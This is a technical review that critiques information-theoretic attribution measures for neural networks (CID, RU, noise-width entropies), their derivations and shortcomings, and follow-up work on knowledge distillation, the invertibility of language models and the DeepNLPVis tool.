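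A second test used the network's own behaviour. Ma and colleagues removed pixels from bird photographs, starting with those that a method rated least important, and measured AlexNet's accuracy. The accuracy fell more slowly with CID's ratings than with those of LRP and three gradient-based methods. This is better evidence that CID identifies pixels the network can do without. However, the test still replaces the removed pixels with some chosen value, a step Ma and colleagues had criticised in earlier deletion methods.

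A CID map takes about 100 forward passes through the network. Ma and colleagues compare this with 300 for Integrated Gradients and 5,000 for LIME, another attribution method. The noise widths must be found separately for each layer. RU also requires a trained decoder, and the count of 100 doesn't include training it.

### Concentration and efficiency

Ma and colleagues plotted concentration against accuracy, with one point per network, and found that more accurate networks usually had higher concentration. To explain this, they wrote on their conference slides that they had "theoretically proved" a positive correlation between concentration and efficiency. They define efficiency as ρ = I(F;Y)/I(X;F), the information a feature F contains about the label Y per nat of information it contains about the image X.

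The derivation starts from the fact that the network computes F from X alone. What F reveals about the label is therefore what the whole image reveals, I(X;Y), minus what one could still learn about the label from the image after seeing F. Ma and colleagues divide this remainder between the object and the background. They write each part as a fraction, γ_obj or γ_bg, of the uncertainty that remains about that region. They also replace the conditional entropy H(X|F) in the denominator with CID:

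ρ = [I(X;Y) − γ_obj H(X_obj|F) − γ_bg H(X_bg|F)] / [H(X) − CID]

CID is the sum of the two regions' uncertainties. If concentration is their difference, the equation becomes

ρ = C₁ + (C₂ × concentration − C₃) / (2(C₄ − CID))

where C₂ = γ_obj − γ_bg and the other C's are also constants. If C₂ is positive, efficiency rises with concentration as long as CID stays the same.

C₂ is positive because Ma and colleagues assume that the fraction of the remaining uncertainty that relates to the label is larger for the object than for the background. This is reasonable for birds, but it assumes much of the conclusion. They also treat the two fractions as constants, although both depend on the feature. If a feature already contains everything the image reveals about the label, neither region can add anything about the label, so both fractions are zero and concentration has no effect on efficiency.

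The algebra also requires concentration to be the difference between the two regions' total entropies, but the definition used in the experiments takes the difference between their averages per pixel. If an object has 100 pixels, the background has 300, and every pixel has a CID of 1 nat, the averages are equal but the totals differ by 200 nats. The two versions can therefore rank networks differently.

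Replacing H(X|F) with CID is also a problem because H(X|F) is an average over all the images the network might receive, while CID concerns small perturbations of one image. CID also rises with β, which the researcher chooses, but H(X|F) doesn't depend on β. Even if one accepts the substitution, the formula supports comparisons only between networks with similar CID, as Ma and colleagues note in the supplement. Deeper networks usually have higher CID, so the formula doesn't justify comparing a VGG with an AlexNet. The derivation gives a reason to expect a link between concentration and efficiency but doesn't prove one, and the evidence for the link with accuracy is the plot.

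Ma and colleagues warn that concentration is unsuitable for tasks that depend on the background. For example, a network that sorts photographs by habitat should keep information about the forest and could discard information about the bird.

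## Do the numbers measure information, and what have others made of them?

The efficiency formula uses CID in place of the conditional entropy H(X|F). Ma and colleagues couldn't have just used the exact quantity. In an ordinary network, exact mutual information is usually either infinite or the same for every layer, so it can't show where the network discards information.

### Exact mutual information

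The mutual information between input and output is infinite even for a layer that computes f = 2x from a number x between 0 and 1. Each further decimal digit of x recovered from f adds log 10, or about 2.3 nats, and the digits never end. Amjad and Geiger showed in 2019 that the mutual information is also infinite in deterministic networks (those that add no randomness) with continuous inputs and standard activation functions.

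Considering only the images in a dataset makes the mutual information finite but not useful. If the activation functions are invertible, two different images almost never produce exactly the same feature, so the feature identifies the image. With 1,000 images, every layer then has the same mutual information of log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

Researchers often round the activations into bins afterwards, but the result then depends on the number of bins. In *Information Bottleneck*, Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022) instead trained networks that rounded each activation to one of 256 values as they ran, which allowed an exact calculation. During training, information about the input fell in the output layer. Among the hidden layers, it fell only in the last one, and only with the tanh activation function. It didn't fall in any hidden layer with ReLU, which VGG networks use. Larger networks with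 many neurons in each layer lost no information.

An exact measurement on the wide layers of a VGG would therefore probably show no loss where CID shows a large one. The tolerance in CID is somewhat like a bin width, because it sets how small a difference in the feature must be to count as none. But the researcher chooses this tolerance, and the network's next layer can respond to smaller differences.

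### Language models that lose nothing

Text consists of separate words, so its mutual information with the hidden state is finite. The 2019 measure is based on the question of how many other sentences could have led to the same hidden state, and for text that question has an exact answer. In one large family of language models, almost certainly no other sentence could have led to the same state.

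The family is decoder-only Transformers, which read text from left to right and include the GPT and Llama models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) considered the squared distance between the final hidden states of two different prompts. This distance is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which is a strong form of smoothness. Such a function is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with no volume. The first case is impossible, because some choice of weights gives the two prompts different states. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same state, and the researchers proved that this remains true after any finite number of ordinary training steps.

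They also compared the final states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two the same in any model they tested. Their algorithm, SipIt, recovers the text from a layer's hidden states at all positions. It works from left to right, trying candidate words until one reproduces the observed state. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average.

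Every layer of such a model keeps the whole sentence, by the definition Guan and colleagues started from. The theorem doesn't cover BERT, which reads in both directions, or the LSTM and CNN in the 2019 study. But it shows that noise widths can grow from layer to layer while every word can still be recovered.

The two results are compatible because the methods consider different inputs. Nikolaou and colleagues compared real prompts, whereas the noise method moves a word's embedding to points that correspond to no word. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly describes language models as invertible for inputs restricted to language but not for arbitrary inputs.

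SipIt's error limit could also serve as a tolerance with a clear meaning. SipIt still recovers the text if the error in each hidden state is less than half the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate words would produce, because an error that small can't make one word look like another. The 2019 and 2022 methods set their tolerance through λ and β, which have no such connection to which inputs someone could tell apart from the feature.

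### Invertible networks and halved filters

Some image networks are invertible by design, so one can compute the input exactly from any layer's feature. These networks discard no information, yet CID can still differ widely between input pixels. Ma and colleagues discuss this case in their supplement and concede that "there is no strict way to quantify" discarding. They explain that an invertible network usually shrinks activations caused by unimportant pixels and enlarges those caused by important ones. They also note that halving the weights of half of a layer's filters loses no information but changes the size of the activations, to which their method is sensitive.

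They reply that they define discarding differently. By their definition, a pixel with high CID contributes little to the numerical value of the feature or of the network's output. This answers the objection, but only by giving up the ordinary meaning of "information". It also treats the feature and the output as if a pixel that contributes little to one always contributes little to the other.

The numbers may not measure information, because rescaling a filter can change them without changing what the network computes. With β = 0.2, a layer that outputs (x₁, x₂) has a CID of 0.61 nats for each input. Halving the second filter gives (x₁, x₂/2), and the values become 0.38 for x₁ and 1.07 for x₂. By CID, the layer now discards more of x₂, even if the next layer doubles its weight on x₂/2 and so keeps the network's output exactly the same.

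Gradient maps failed the rescaling test, and CID is sure to pass it only if every filter in a layer is multiplied by the same factor. In a ReLU network, one can rescale each filter separately and compensate in the next layer. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different CIDs, which weakens the case for CID over gradients.

### What CID computes when the noise is small

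A short derivation from the definitions shows how close CID is to a gradient. Let Jᵢ be the gradient of the feature with respect to pixel i, that is, the list of rates at which the feature's numbers change as the pixel changes. If the noise is small enough for the layer to be nearly linear, the average squared change in the feature is

E‖h(x + ε) − f‖² ≈ Σᵢ σᵢ²‖Jᵢ‖²

There are no cross terms because the noise on each pixel is independent. By the same approximation, the layer's sensitivity is δ_f² = Σᵢ‖Jᵢ‖². The total entropy is greatest when each of the n pixels uses an equal share of the tolerance βδ_f², so

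σᵢ² = βδ_f² / (n‖Jᵢ‖²)

and the CID of pixel i is

CIDᵢ = ½ log(2πeβ) − log(‖Jᵢ‖ / J_rms)

where J_rms = δ_f/√n is the root-mean-square size of the gradients. The first term is the same for every pixel. The second is the logarithm of the pixel's gradient relative to the rest of the image. A CID map is therefore a gradient map on a logarithmic scale, turned upside down. Averaging over the pixels gives the earlier formula for a layer's CID.

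The formula also simplifies concentration. Subtracting the object's average CID from the background's cancels β and J_rms, leaving the logarithm of the ratio of the geometric mean gradient on the object to that on the background. A researcher could estimate this from ordinary gradients without fitting any noise.

The approximation can be poor for pixels with very small gradients. These pixels get much wider noise than the others, and over that range the layer may no longer be nearly linear. CID then reflects larger changes that a gradient doesn't capture. This difference between the two methods mainly concerns the pixels that matter least.

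The same reasoning applies to the 2019 measure, using the gradient of the hidden state with respect to a word's embedding. In an independent digit-counting test by De Cao and colleagues, the noise widths scored much like Integrated Gradients. This may be partly because both depend largely on gradients.

### Changes that cancel

Suppose one layer outputs (x₁, x₂) and another outputs only x₁ + x₂. The first keeps both numbers, while the second outputs 3 for both (1, 2) and (0, 3). Yet each input has a gradient of size 1 in both layers, so δ_f² is 2 in both. With β = 0.2, all the noise variances are 0.2 and every CID is 0.61 nats in both layers.

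CID misses the loss because it treats the noise on the two inputs as independent. Raising x₁ by some amount and lowering x₂ by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged, but independent noise rarely makes matching changes. If the noise could be correlated, it could spread without limit in that direction, and the entropy for x₁ + x₂ would be infinite.

Real layers have many such directions. A standard VGG-16 takes in 150,528 numbers, and its first fully connected layer outputs 4,096. To a first approximation, small changes to the image along at least 146,432 independent directions have no effect on that layer. Allowing correlated noise would therefore make the linear estimate infinite for every image. Assuming independent noise keeps CID finite, but it also leaves most of what such a layer loses out of the measurement.

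Ma and colleagues themselves use a sum of pixels to show why they need RU as well as CID, which doesn't detect the information lost in the sum. A decoder that receives only x₁ + x₂ can't separate the two numbers, and its best guess for each may be half the sum. With a tolerance of 0.4, its mean squared error for each input is (x₁ − x₂)²/4 + 0.1. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, that makes RU 1.47 nats. For the layer that outputs both numbers, a perfect decoder has an error of 0.2, from the noise alone, and RU is lower, at 0.61 nats.

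It does so only for images in which the two inputs differ. If x₁ and x₂ are equal, halving the sum gives the right value for each, and RU falls to 0.27. As with the pixel in the white wall, RU measures what a decoder can reconstruct, including what it infers from regularities in the images.

### Knowledge points

Zhang's group then used the noise widths to explain why distillation can work better than ordinary training. *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) divided each image into a 16 × 16 grid and fitted one noise width to each cell. It counted a cell as a "visual concept" if its entropy was at least 0.2 nats below the background average (0.25 for AlexNet). *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to text and three-dimensional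 shapes and renamed these cells "knowledge points".

A threshold of 0.2 nats requires the noise on the cell to be at least 18% narrower than is typical of the background. For small noise, this means the layer is at least 22% more sensitive to the cell than to the background. This is a modest requirement for calling something knowledge, and meeting it doesn't show that the network recognises a beak or a wing.

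The researchers tested three hypotheses by comparing a distilled network, called the student, with a baseline network that had the same architecture but learned from labels alone. They expected the student to have more knowledge points on the object than the baseline, to acquire them all at about the same time, and to abandon fewer of them during training. The student first learned only to reproduce the teacher's features at one layer, and the layers above that one then learned from labels.

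The clearest results came from VGG-16 networks trained on bird photographs. In the first fully connected layer, the student had an average of 43.77 points on the bird, and the baseline had 22.50. Before their counts peaked, the student's weights moved a total of 0.64 times their initial size, and the baseline's moved 2.38 times. The student kept 66% of all the points on the bird that it had at any stage, while the baseline kept 50%.

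But the teacher had first trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, and the baseline had not. The student could therefore have benefited from its teacher's extra training data rather than from distillation itself. In a separate comparison, Cheng and colleagues trained a teacher from scratch on the bird photographs.

| VGG-16 network | Points on the bird | Share of all points that are on the bird |
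|---|---|---|
| Student of a teacher pre-trained on ImageNet | 43.77 | 0.84 |
| Student of a teacher trained from scratch | 29.57 | 0.75 |
| Baseline | 22.50 | 0.68 |

Without the pre-training, the student's lead over the baseline shrinks from about 21 points to 7. On a second dataset, of land mammals, the lead disappears in the same layer, where the student has 35.98 points on the animal and the baseline has 36.47. In the next layer the student is ahead again, 42.74 to 36.35. The shape experiments in the 2022 paper have a similar weakness, since the teacher was trained on all the training data and the student and baseline on a tenth of it.

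The results also vary with the architecture. For ResNet-152, the deepest network tested, the student had slightly fewer points on the bird than the baseline in all three layers. Cheng and colleagues explained the exceptions to their second and third hypotheses by the shallowness of AlexNet and VGG-11. Shallowness can't explain the result for ResNet-50, where the student's weights moved more than eight times as far as the baseline's before the number of points peaked in the last layer.

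Zhang and colleagues checked whether their choices of grid and threshold affected the results. With VGG-16 and VGG-19, the student had more points on the bird than the baseline did with three grid sizes and three thresholds, but at the lowest threshold it also had more points on the background. The student's advantage in these networks is therefore fairly robust, though the comparison with the scratch-trained teacher suggests that much of it comes from pre-training.

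### A visual tool for language models

DeepNLPVis, a tool by Li and colleagues for finding faults in text classifiers, builds directly on the 2019 measure. Xiting Wang co-wrote both papers, so this wasn't a fully independent use.

DeepNLPVis, by Li and colleagues, adds noise to a word's representation in a hidden layer and measures the effect on the prediction score, whereas the original method, by Guan and colleagues, adds noise to the input words and measures the effect on a hidden layer. The DeepNLPVis measure therefore concerns what the layer passes on to the output. Li and colleagues also added the direction of a word's influence and the relationships between words, which they found missing from the original. To find phrases, they estimate how much information each word's hidden state contains about every other word, then group neighbouring words with similar estimates.

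The direction comes from the average change in the score when noise replaces part of the word's representation. If the average score for "favourable" falls, the word was presumably favourable. But in a nearly linear model, the noise would raise the score as often as it lowered it, so the average change would be zero whatever the word meant. Small noise doesn't obscure the word, so the sign is reliable only when the noise is wide enough to do so.

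In a case study, an expert used the tool on a BERT model that classified film reviews from SST-2. The tool showed that the model treated "dvd" as strongly negative. The word appeared in 39 negative and 14 positive training sentences, so the model had apparently learned a coincidence. The expert deleted "dvd" and one other word from the affected sentences, corrected two labels and retrained the model, which then correctly classified eight sentences it had previously got wrong. The measure helped the expert find a fault that overall accuracy would not have revealed.

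The expert then inserted a small trainable module into the last four layers, because words such as "love" and "bad" seemed to contribute too little. Accuracy rose from 93.23% to 93.92%, or about 13 more correct answers among 1,821 test sentences. The study didn't compare this result with that of a developer who added the same module without the tool, so the gain isn't evidence for the measure.

Another expert examined an LSTM with pre-trained word representations. In the sentences it misclassified, the important words included "with" and "in". The expert took this as support for the 2019 suggestion that recurrent networks struggle to filter out irrelevant words. This LSTM was right 88.53% of the time, so it provides somewhat better evidence than the original study's grammar model, which nearly failed at its task. But the expert looked for these words only in the LSTM's mistakes, where we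 would expect a model to have relied on the wrong words.
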